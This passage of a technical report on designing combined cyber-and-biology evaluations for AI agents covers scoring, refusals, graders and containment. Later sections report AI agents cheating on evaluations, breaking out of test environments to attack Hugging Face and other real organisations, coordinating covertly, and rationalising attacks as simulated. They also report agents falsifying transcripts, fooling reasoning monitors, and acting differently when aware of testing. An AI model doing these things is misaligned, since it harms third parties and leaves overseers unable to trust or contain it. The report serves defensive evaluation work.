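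Ackerman and colleagues also criticise earlier benchmarks for missing the links between parts of a threat. In one of their examples, a model fails three-quarters of the questions, but its correct answers together provide fairly complete help with one task, so its low average score would understate the risk. They address this by grouping questions by task, so that testers can see where a model is strong.

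How much such a cluster matters depends on the actor. Suppose 100 questions cover ten stages equally. One model answers four questions correctly on every stage, and another answers all ten on five stages and none on the rest. The second model scores higher, 50 to 40, and would be more useful to someone stuck at one of those five stages. An actor who needs help with all ten would still fail with it. Grouping questions by stage is an improvement because it shows this pattern. However, the model still answers each prompt separately, so no run tests the links between stages that the benchmark's structure lays out.

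### ABC-Bench's treatment of a chain

Liu and colleagues set out seven principles for agent benchmarks. Tasks should measure skills that could help a malicious actor while revealing as little as possible, and the system under test should have tools. Together, the tasks should cover a range of skills and correspond to steps in a pathway to harm. Scoring should be objective and repeatable, testers should be able to run many assessments quickly, and the benchmark should include a precisely described human baseline.

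The pathway principle comes closest to what a combined suite needs. Liu and colleagues argue that if each task matches a step in the pathway, testers can use the tasks to estimate whether a model would succeed at the whole pathway. They acknowledge that their three tasks leave steps out, and SecureBio describes the tasks as covering "a slice of the risk pathway". Even a complete set would support only an estimate, for the same reasons that apply whenever testers multiply separate scores.

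Two of the other principles, repeatable scoring and quick assessment, are harder to meet when the steps run in sequence. Scoring is easiest to repeat when every agent starts from the same material, but in a linked run each agent brings different material to the second stage. Linked runs are also slower, because their stages must run one after another, while short separate tasks can run side by side. A combined suite could keep most of its tasks short and separate, and use linked runs only for the few handovers that matter most.

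A combined test can check its stages against real incidents, as in the Frontier Model Forum's cyber guidance. It can also borrow from the two biological designs by labeling tasks as necessary or optional, as Ackerman and colleagues do, and by requiring the agent to produce something a program can check, as Liu and colleagues do.

### Alone, with a novice or with an expert

Before writing tasks, testers have to decide whose performance they want to measure. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies' cyber thresholds mostly concern models that could help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, or that could carry out attacks without human help. The companies' frameworks generally don't discuss highly skilled attackers, although the Forum notes that such attackers may be able to do the most harm. In biology, NTI likewise wants evaluators to distinguish between lowering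 the barrier for less skilled actors and extending what capable actors can do.

| Question | Design | What a positive result supports | What a negative result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do the whole alone? | The agent works unaided from the stated starting access | An actor would need little skill for the stages tested | Whether a person could rescue the agent when it gets stuck |
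| Does it help a novice? | Novices work with or without the agent, at random | People with a similar background and resources would do better with it | Whether a larger study, or better training with the agent, would show a benefit |
| Does it help an expert? | Experts work with or without the agent, at random | Similar experts would work faster or better, or attempt more | Whether experts would benefit on harder problems |

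None of the positive results extends to stages that the test left out.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend running three conditions on the same tasks: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. They measure uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

and compare the pair with the better of its two members through a second ratio,

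S = (performance with AI) / (the higher of the person's and the AI's performance alone)

Suppose novices complete a harmless task 4% of the time alone and 28% of the time with an agent, and the agent alone completes it 30% of the time. Then U is large, at 7, but S is only 0.93, so the novices added nothing and were probably just passing on the agent's work. Testing the agent alone would have been much cheaper and provided nearly all the same information.

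The uplift ratio works better for novices than for experts. If experts already succeed 60% of the time, U can't exceed 1.67 even if every expert succeeds with the agent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning studies to detect the smallest worrying effect and give a ratio of 5 as an example, but a success rate above 20% can't rise fivefold. For experts, testers would do better to measure the time taken, the quality of the result or the number of designs completed, which can all still improve.

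At the other extreme, the ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that AI has given people a new capability, and call for the highest level of scrutiny. This is reasonable, but a small control group can easily have no successes by chance. If the true success rate without AI is 4%, all 30 novices in a control group will fail about 29% of the time.

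A pathway that spans two fields also complicates the distinction between novice and expert. A trained biologist who has never broken into a computer is an expert at one stage and a novice at another. An agent might help this person a great deal with the cyber stage and not at all with the biology. A study that recruited only people with neither skill, or only people with both, would miss this effect. A combined test is most relevant for an actor who has biological training but lacks digital access, so biologists with no security background are probably the first group to study.

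Studies with people take months, and new models appear much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past studies to predict uplift from benchmark scores, and running new trials mainly when the prediction looks worrying. This would require many uplift studies on comparable tasks, and none exist for tasks that combine cyber operations and biology. A first suite would have to start by testing the agent alone, and any claim about human uplift would be a guess until someone ran a trial.

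### Stand-in tasks

Testers can't ask anyone to complete a dangerous pathway, so they use a stand-in, a harmless task that needs the same skill. The central difficulty in designing the tests is that making a stand-in safer means making it less like the dangerous task, so success at it becomes weaker evidence that an agent could do the dangerous task.

Harmless tasks are often better documented than the dangerous ones they stand in for. Liu and colleagues found that agents did best where published protocols existed and worst where they had to work out something new. The most convenient stand-ins in biology, such as common marker proteins, are among the best-documented materials in the field, so testing with them could exaggerate how well an agent would do on something less familiar. A harmless task can also understate an agent's ability if it includes a difficulty that the dangerous task lacks.

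Test tasks are sometimes only very loosely related to the threat they stand in for. The Frontier Model Forum mentions SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents repair ordinary software bugs, as an example of connecting a threat model to an evaluation. Agents that are good at repairing software are probably also better at attacking it, but a high score could also reflect abilities that an attacker hardly needs.

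Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing many tasks along the same set of dimensions, calculating how similar any two are, and checking whether scores on a stand-in task predict scores on other tasks within a stated range of similarity. Their example of a passing mark is an R² above 0.25 on tasks not used to fit the prediction. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the prediction explains, so up to three-quarters could remain unexplained. At exactly 0.25, the typical error would be only about 13% smaller than if the researchers had guessed the average score every time. That may be enough for ranking models, but it is a weak basis for deciding whether to release one.

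Researchers can also validate predictions this way only on tasks they can safely run. They could test whether the prediction holds on harmless tasks that are increasingly similar to the dangerous one. If it did, they could be more confident about the dangerous task, though they would still be extrapolating. Some institutions can go further than others. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* mentions private tests of workflows that correspond directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them. Such tests give stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot check it.

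As with tests of knowledge, a failure on a stand-in can be more informative than a success. NTI adds that this holds only if the test is sensitive to the skill in question and the testers have made a proper effort to get the best out of the system. But as agents improve, they will fail fewer of the easy stand-ins, and testers will lose this relatively firm evidence.

Tasks that are both realistic and safe are easier to build in cybersecurity than in biology. A practice network can closely resemble a real one and still be harmless because it is isolated. Isolation helps less in biology, since a realistic design or procedure would be hazardous information wherever the agent produced it. A combined suite is therefore likely to have biological tasks that are much less realistic than its cyber tasks, and its overall score can't support a stronger conclusion about danger than the biological tasks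 allow.

### A harmless combined test

In a small example that combines these choices, the testers build a fictitious company network, isolated from the internet, and place an invented token somewhere on it. The agent starts with an ordinary user's account on the network. Outside the network, the testers give the agent a table of brightness readings for twelve variants of a fluorescent protein, a harmless marker that laboratories use to make cells glow. The agent has to say which variant keeps the largest share of its brightness after gentle warming.

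The token has to carry information that the analysis needs, not just give access to the table. Here it is a layout key, a short code that records which variant was in each position on the laboratory plate and which positions were blank. Without the key, an agent can't tell which variant each reading belongs to. The testers generate a new layout for every run, so an agent can't know the answer from its training. They also require the key along with the answer, so a lucky guess doesn't count.

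The network also holds an earlier draft of the key in which some positions are wrong. An agent that uses the draft will reach a plausible but incorrect answer. It has a fair chance to notice the mistake, because one of the positions the draft marks as blank glows brightly. Noticing this takes a little biological sense, and correcting it means going back to the network for the right file. A program can check the key and the answer, and the testers can work out beforehand which wrong answer the draft will produce.

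This test is meant to measure whether an agent can recognise, check and use what it has retrieved. Its biology is far too simple to indicate whether an agent could help with anything dangerous, and a suite of tests would need harder versions of both halves.

### Passing on the agent's own result

As in the yeast example, the testers can let the agent continue with whatever it found or give it the correct version. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 100 linked runs the agent retrieves the final key 50 times, the draft 20 times, and no key 30 times. It gets the right answer in 40 of the 50 runs with the final key and in none of the runs with the draft. When the testers supply the final key at the start, the agent is right 90% of the time.

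Testers could report a success rate of 40% or 90% for the same agent and the same analysis, depending on the test's design. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (Paskov, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that such choices, which testers often leave implicit, affect what results imply about risk.

The two designs also correspond to different actors. A supplied key matches an insider who already has the file, or a group in which someone else obtained it. This design measures what the agent adds to the biology. A linked run matches an outsider who depends on the agent for both stages. Linked runs alone would reveal little about the biology skills of an agent that rarely gets through the network, and supplied-key runs alone would not test whether the agent can choose the right file.

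A third condition helps explain the gap. The testers give each key found in a linked run to a fresh copy of the agent, which has a full budget and no record of the earlier work. In the example, 70 runs found a key and 40 of those succeeded, or 57%. If the fresh copies succeed 90% of the time with a final key and never with a draft, they will succeed in about 45 of the 70, or 64%. Of the 33 points between 57% and 90%, about 26 would then come from bringing back a draft instead of the final key. The other seven would come from problems the agent has when it continues in the same run, such as running short of budget or losing track of its notes.

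Seventy runs would be far too few to establish the smaller effect, a seven-point difference. Testers would need more than 700 runs in each condition to detect it reliably, so they might try to find only the larger cause.

It would also be useful to give the agent the draft key on purpose, leave the final key on the network, and count how often the agent notices the glowing blank. This would measure how often the agent checks, without waiting for it to make the mistake on its own.

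### Human baselines for mixed skills

An agent's score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people would score on the same tasks. For this comparison in ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues were able to recruit biologists who also programmed. Experts in both biology and network intrusion are probably much rarer, and the few there are may not be typical of any actor in the threat model.

Testers could instead use a team with one specialist from each field. Vaccaro and colleagues allow for groups as well as individuals in their human conditions. In the example, a security specialist might quickly retrieve the key without noticing anything wrong with it, while a biologist would notice the glowing blank but could not have reached the file. Working as a team adds a handover, because the biologist has to explain to the security specialist what the right file would look like. The team's score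 therefore depends on how well two strangers communicate, so testers should let each team practise together on a different task first.

Testers could also have each specialist do only the stage in their own field, starting from supplied material. This is cheaper and gives a clear standard for each stage, but multiplying the results would ignore the handover between specialists, just as it ignores the agent's handover between stages. For a lone actor with one skill, the right baseline is a single specialist attempting both stages with ordinary tools. That specialist will usually fail, and the failure rate is part of what the testers want to know. The right baseline depends on the actor, so testers should choose it when they write the threat model, before they see any scores.

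ABC-Bench offers lessons for recruiting and supporting the participants. Liu and colleagues suggest letting experts use their usual tools and giving them feedback on early tasks before they start later ones. They also suspect that motivation varied. Participants who used the full time allowed earned $40 an hour, which is low for people with their qualifications. To enforce the ban on AI, the researchers used screenshots from the hiring platform and compared submissions with answers written by models. A combined test would need similar checks, and they'll become more important as specialists in both fields get used to working with agents.

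Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of an expert. Researchers running a combined test should therefore report the participants' background in each field, their tools, their time limit and their pay, and avoid the phrase "expert level".

### Simulated and physical laboratory stages

The last choice is whether to run the biological stage in a laboratory or simulate it. A simulated stage is quick, cheap and identical every time, which fits the principles of repeatable scoring and rapid assessment. But a simulator can include only the failures its designers thought of. For example, robot software can confirm that a program moves the right volumes, but the reaction may still fail because a reagent is old or a seal has leaked.

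Physical runs include those failures, but they take time and materials. Their results also depend on the laboratory and the people who assist, as in ABC-Bench's laboratory trial. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* places laboratory work by agents in its high-risk tier because the risk grows more with the agent's autonomy than with the sophistication of any single output. A physical test should therefore record every time a person helped, since a success with twenty interventions supports a very different conclusion from a success with none.

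As a compromise for the fluorescent protein, the testers could measure the real variants once, at several temperatures and with several repeats, and store the results. When an agent asks for a measurement, a program returns one of the stored readings. The agent must handle real measurement noise and the occasional failed sample, and the testers can run the stage hundreds of times at almost no cost. The method fails if the agent asks for an experiment the testers haven't run, which will happen more often as agents become more inventive.

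A suite could use stored or simulated results for most runs and repeat a few in a real laboratory to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. A change in the ranking would show that the simulation was leaving out something important. The physical runs would be too few to estimate a success rate, but they might reveal which failures to add to the simulator.

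## Scoring long tasks, partial progress and refusals

A run of the fluorescent protein test can end with a right answer, a wrong answer, a refusal halfway through or an exhausted budget. The agent can also cheat. Testers have to decide how to score each case, and their choices can produce very different scores from the same runs.

### Completion and milestones

The completion rate matches the threat model most closely, because an actor who stops partway doesn't cause the harm at the end of the pathway. But most agents may never finish a hard test, and completion rates of zero don't show which agents came close. Testers therefore also count milestones, or checkable points of progress, such as the 32 steps in AISI's cyber range The Last Ones.

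Suppose a harmless test has eight milestones in a fixed order, and two agents each attempt it ten times. Agent A stops at the fifth milestone in every run. Agent B finishes five runs and stops at the second milestone in the other five.

| | Runs reaching milestones 1 and 2 | Runs reaching milestones 3 to 5 | Runs reaching milestones 6 to 8 | Average milestones | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
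| Agent A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Agent B | 100% | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 of 10 |

Both agents average five milestones, but only Agent B ever finishes. Agent A gets stuck after the fifth milestone in every run, and a better tool or a little human help might get it through. The average doesn't show either fact, so a report has to give the number of runs, the completion rate and the share of runs that reached each milestone. Readers can add up those shares to get the average, but they can't work out the shares from the average.

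An agent that reaches five of eight milestones could be less than five-eighths of the way to the goal, because the last three may be much harder. In a combined test, the choice of milestones could also tilt the score towards one field. Testers can easily divide a cyber stage into many small steps, whereas a biological analysis may have only one or two. If six of the eight milestones were cyber steps, an agent that did no biology could score 75%. Counting each field's milestones separately would prevent this.

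Partial credit raises a similar problem. Under Liu and colleagues' scoring, a robot program could score well and still fail to join the DNA because one volume was wrong. Lee and colleagues instead split the requirements into two groups, one for using the tool's main functions and one for the protein produced. For each group, they counted the attempts that met every requirement. An agent that ran the tool properly but submitted a protein of the wrong length passed the first group and failed the second, which is more informative than a score of five out of six.

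### Where long runs fail

A low completion rate doesn't show which skill an agent lacks. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could note a piece of information early in a simulated security exercise and use it many steps later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed all 15 runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15. In nine of its ten failed runs, Flash never came across the information, so those failures don't show whether it could have retained and used it. It completed five of the six runs in which it did come across the information.

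The records of the failed runs suggested that Flash got stuck on an earlier step. To test this, the researchers ran the exercise with 92 different set-ups. In each, one agent got a hint about that step and another got an equally long message with no useful information. Among the 87 pairs with usable results, the hint raised the share of runs that found the information from 65.5% to 95.4%.

The same hint had the opposite effect on the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, lowering the share from 98.9% to 79.1%. Only 36.1% of the newer model's runs that found the information went on to finish, compared with 97.6% for the older model. Shao and colleagues did not establish why. Their result suggests that testers should repeat the diagnosis for each new model, because it may fail for a different reason than the last one did.

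In a combined test, the handover is the most useful point for this kind of diagnosis. In the layout key example, the 30 linked runs in which the agent found no key lower the completion rate but don't test its biology skills. Testers should therefore publish the 57% success rate for runs in which the agent found a key alongside the 40% rate for all runs.

The 57% may still be misleading, because the runs in which the agent found a key may not be typical. If it usually found the key quickly in those runs, they had more budget left for the analysis than the other runs would have had.

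Agents sometimes never use the skill a test is meant to measure. In another of Shao and colleagues' exercises, agents were supposed to retry a doubtful step so that the researchers could compare what happened next, but none did so in 20 runs. Designers of a combined test could use a few trial runs to check whether agents reach the handover often enough to produce meaningful results.

### Refusals as missing data

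An agent's score depends on how testers count refusals. If an agent is given a task 20 times, refuses in 8 runs and succeeds in 6 of the other 12, its score is 30% when testers count refusals as failures and 50% when they leave them out.

The 30% success rate across all 20 runs is useful for showing how often the model, with its current safeguards, did the task when asked, but it doesn't measure capability. The 50% success rate across the 12 runs without a refusal measures capability only if the agent would have done equally well in the eight runs it refused. If it would have failed all eight, its success rate is 30%, and if it would have succeeded in all eight, the rate is 70% (14 out of 20). The results alone can't narrow this range.

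The two limits always differ by the refusal rate, here 40 percentage points. If the agent kept refusing at the same rate, the range would be as wide after 2,000 runs as after 20. Having few runs adds the ordinary sampling uncertainty to this range.

The refusals in ABC-Bench show how much this can matter. Liu and colleagues excluded refused samples from their averages and flagged the scores of models that refused at least half of the samples. The table applies the same limits to their fragment design task, on the assumption that every sample counts equally.

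| Model | Reported mean | Refused | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 comes first among these models when refusals are left out and third when they count as zero. The comparison with human experts depends less on how refusals are scored, because even the lowest possible mean in the table, 0.34, is slightly above the experts' mean of 0.33. The three models that refused every sample of the screening task could have scored anywhere from 0 to 1 on it.

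Refusals don't occur at random, so leaving them out can bias the results. The models in ABC-Bench refused most often on the screening task and hardly at all on the robot task. Lee and colleagues likewise saw more denials (their term for refusals and filter blocks together) when a question described a risky purpose. The missing results therefore tend to come from the tasks closest to the threat model. They also tend to come from the models testers most want to understand. On one of the RAND tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 declined every attempt, although the researchers expected them to be among the most capable models in the study.

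Agents may still refuse many harmless stand-in tasks. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold on 61 legitimate research tasks, and each combination refused between 7% and 74% of them. For GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the tasks and the model itself declined 4%. Testers should record the two separately because a developer may be able to switch off a filter for a test, but changing what the model declines requires a different version of the model.

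A refusal partway through a run also leaves every later stage untested. Lee and colleagues ended each attempt at the first refusal. Most refusals came at the start, but some came after the agent had done part of the task. In a combined test, refusals could easily cluster at the handover, where the agent first sees biological material.

Suppose an agent gets through the network in 12 of 20 linked runs. It then refuses to continue in 8 of those 12 and gives the right answer in 3 of the other 4. It has completed 15% of runs, but it might have completed up to 55% without the refusals. Dropping the 8 refused runs would also distort the cyber score, lowering it from 60% (12 of 20) to 33% (4 of 12). Testers should therefore keep the milestones that the agent reached before refusing and mark the later ones as missing.

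Evaluators also need to define in advance what counts as a refusal. Liu and colleagues included partial answers in which the agent cited safety concerns, and used a language model to find such cases in the transcripts. Grok tended to give up on the design tool, but Lee and colleagues did not count this as a refusal because Grok gave the hardware as its reason.

Technical faults leave gaps of the same kind. In Shao and colleagues' study of Gemini 2.5 Flash, software errors cut off 7 of 276 runs. The researchers recalculated the main result twice, assuming first that all the missing runs went one way and then that they all went the other, rather than counting them as failures or quietly repeating them. The conclusion held both times. Testers could do the same with refusals, although a high refusal rate will often leave no firm conclusion.

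### Computing budgets

An agent may also fail because testers stopped it too soon. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how scores rise with the number of tokens a model is allowed to use. The researchers, most of them at AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks.

The cyber scores were the least settled. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, the oldest probably because it was unable to get any further, and the newest, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, probably because it was already reaching most of the milestones.

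Results in other fields varied. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on a set of only 12 difficult mathematics problems. Raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added less than half a percentage point on a set of medical questions. None of the seven benchmarks was specifically about biology, so it is unclear which pattern a biological stage would follow. A stage in which the agent runs analyses and checks them is probably more like the cyber tasks than the medical questions.

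Newer models usually did better at large budgets, mainly because they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Testing only at a small budget can therefore hide progress between generations. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores for a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Scores at larger budgets are relevant to better-funded actors.

For a combined test, the total tokens used by each milestone would also be worth publishing, because readers could then tell whether an agent that failed the analysis had run short of its token budget.

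Scores also depend on whether the agent learns that an answer is wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, repeated submissions added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they weren't. Someone breaking into a computer usually gets this kind of feedback, because a login either works or fails, but someone interpreting a table of growth readings doesn't. If testers tell an agent that its biological conclusion is wrong and let it try again, they will overstate what it could do for an actor who doesn't know the correct answer.

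The same caution applies when testers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. On the medical questions, splitting a fixed budget across ten attempts raised the share with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%, but an actor would still need a way to pick out the good answer.

### Checks by programs and by language models

Liu and colleagues prefer to grade answers with a program where possible, then with a language model that testers have shown to be reliable, and with human experts only as a last resort because they are slow. Programs can grade cyber stages well, as existing cyber tests show. They can also check a biological stage that ends in a single answer, such as the name of the brightest variant, but they can't easily grade an explanation of why one set of readings is more trustworthy than another.

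Language models can grade such explanations, but the evidence for their accuracy is mixed. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in preliminary work that an automated grader matched human experts at scoring laboratory protocols, but they said firm conclusions would need a more rigorous study.

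Lee and colleagues' later validation was less encouraging. They used programs to calculate their main scores and language models to answer extra questions about how the agents had worked, such as whether an agent had checked its own output. To test the language models as graders, they prepared transcripts that clearly met or failed each requirement and had a biology expert review them. They tried 14 models and combined them into juries of three that decided by majority vote.

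The best juries for the four tasks were right on 94.4%, 88.9%, 75% and 68.8% of the items. Each task had only 16 or 18 items, half of which should have passed. The lowest figure is 11 out of 16, which random guessing would match or beat about one time in ten. Choosing the best of many possible juries on so few items also tends to overstate the chosen jury's accuracy. When the researchers reran the juries to test consistency, their accuracy fell to between 62.5% and 88.9%.

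Consistency was a poor guide to accuracy. One model gave the same verdicts in all ten repeats but was right on only 62.5% of the items. Some graders refused to grade, including three of the 14 on one task, so refusals can leave gaps in the grading as well as in the agent runs. Graders also had little evidence to judge when an agent recorded little of its reasoning, which is why Grok received low marks.

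Grading errors distort results most when success is rare, as it may well be in a combined test. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of runs, and a grader judges 75% of successes and 75% of failures correctly. The grader will correctly pass 7.5% of all runs and wrongly pass another 22.5%, so the reported success rate will be 30%. With a grader that is right 94.4% of the time, the reported rate would be about 14.5%, still about 45% higher than the true rate.

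For the biological stages, it would therefore be sensible to ask for an answer that a program can check, and to use a language model only to grade the accompanying explanation. The model could grade against an expert's list of required points, as in SecureBio's World Class Biology, and experts could grade a sample of the same explanations to estimate how often the model errs. That sample should be much larger than 16.

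### Cheating

An agent can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules of the test. In June 2026, this prevented METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, from settling on a score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

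METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, published by Transformer, reports that counting the same runs as successes raised the figure to more than 270 hours. According to R&D World, leaving those runs out gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, although the finding is unfavorable to the company.

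Testers can treat refusals in the same three ways. The 11.3-hour figure would place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the 270-hour figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Anyone who saw only one of the figures would badly misjudge how much is known.

Cheating is harder to define in a cyber test, because finding an unforeseen way in is part of the skill. One workable rule is to accept only what a real attacker could also have done. An unexpected route through the practice network would then count as a success, but reading the testers' answer file or changing the scoring program would not, since no real network contains either.

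In the layout key example, an agent that found the answer file could submit the right key and the right variant without analysing anything. Testers should publish the number of such runs and the score under each treatment. Even then, any cheating they don't detect will look like success.

### Awareness of being tested

An agent that recognises that it is being tested might make less effort or refuse more often, which would lower its score. It might also conclude that nobody can be hurt and take steps it would otherwise avoid, which could raise its score. Testers therefore can't assume that the score is too low and adjust for it.

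A combined test would contain many clues that it is a test, such as an invented company, a network with no staff activity and a conveniently placed draft file. Agents can infer more from a task than its designers intend. Liu and colleagues did not state the purpose of their screening task in the prompt, but several newer OpenAI and Anthropic models inferred it and refused. Those models recognised a possible misuse, which is different from recognising a test, but both depend on clues in the task.

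Testers could check whether an agent's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by running two versions of a test that differ only in how artificial they seem. They could call the company "Example Ltd" in half the runs and give it a plausible name in the rest, keeping the files and weaknesses the same. A clear difference in completion or refusal rates would suggest that awareness has an effect. If the rates were the same, awareness might have no effect, or the agent might have recognised both versions as tests.

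The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these possibilities. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, and testers with such access could search it for remarks about being in a test. A remark would be good evidence that the agent had noticed, but the absence of one would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its behavior.

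## Containing the agent and protecting the test's contents

A combined test could cause harm if the agent acts on real systems outside the test, or if the test's contents teach someone how to carry out an attack. Agents have already acted on real systems several times in cyber evaluations, so testers know a good deal about that risk. Harm from the test's contents is harder to observe, because a reader could learn something dangerous without anyone finding out.

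### Agents that acted outside their tests

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to the agents.

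Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol had also cheated in METR's own evaluation, but this time the cheating harmed another company.

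OpenAI had missed some warnings. One of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and agent activity caused an outage on 4 July. The people who dealt with the outage didn't know what the messages meant, so they fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the evaluations resume. OpenAI also hadn't used its monitors for models' written reasoning in these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

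OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. It is also separating risky work more strictly from the internet. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in 6 of 141,006 runs, its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, which hadn't noticed. Irregular supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it open. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, Mythos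 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic corrected this account in September with *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier explanation that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

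AISI had a different kind of failure, because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases people's vigilance had prevented it, rather than a technical barrier. The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

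AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It was then able to resume most of its testing.

### Isolation for a suite with biological stages

None of these incidents involved biology, but similar failures would be more serious in a combined suite if its agents could reach a laboratory or a company that sells biological materials. Showing that a success rate is below 1% would take 299 runs. If those runs had open internet access, about 25 would include unauthorised actions at the rate AISI saw. The true number would depend heavily on the model, but testers can't treat such behaviour as a freak event.

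A combined suite should therefore have no live network, real laboratory account, connected equipment or real supplier. Each can be replaced with a harmless substitute, though this makes the test less realistic.

| Connection to remove | What could go wrong | Replacement | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live network | The agent acts on real systems or people | Stored copies of public databases and software | Anything the testers didn't think to store |
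| Laboratory account | The agent changes real records or bookings | An account on an imitation system | The quirks of real laboratory software |
| Connected equipment | A machine carries out an instruction nobody has checked | Stored measurements, or a person who checks and loads each program | Quick feedback from new experiments |
| Supplier | A company ships goods or has to investigate a false alarm | An imitation order form with fixed replies | The judgement of a real supplier's staff |

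Existing biological tasks would need some changes to meet these conditions. Two of the three tasks in ABC-Bench let the agent search the web (Liu et al.). Web access may be acceptable in a test of biology alone, but a combined test would give it to an agent that testers had just told to break into a computer system, probably with its cyber safeguards off.

Switching off safeguards gives a better measure of an agent's capability but makes the agent more dangerous to test. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. Testers have to remove those protections to measure what the model could do without them, so they need stronger barriers around the model.

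A single barrier is not enough to contain an agent during testing. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside cyber evaluators to block internet access by default, verify the set-up before each evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision. Evaluators should also monitor runs live and end any that go out of scope. OpenAI similarly says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it no longer relies on isolation alone and that it trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

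American government agencies issued similar advice in October 2026. Their ten voluntary practices include letting agents reach only approved addresses, through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.) Restricting access this way is a reasonable compromise for a cyber test that needs some outside access. A combined test could usually do without any, because testers can store the few databases it needs.

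Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A combined suite should therefore also have a simple program that stops a run whenever anything tries to leave the test network, whatever reason the agent gives. The agent should also have no access to the logs. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. In a combined test, a false record could hide whether the agent used the file it retrieved or got the answer some other way.

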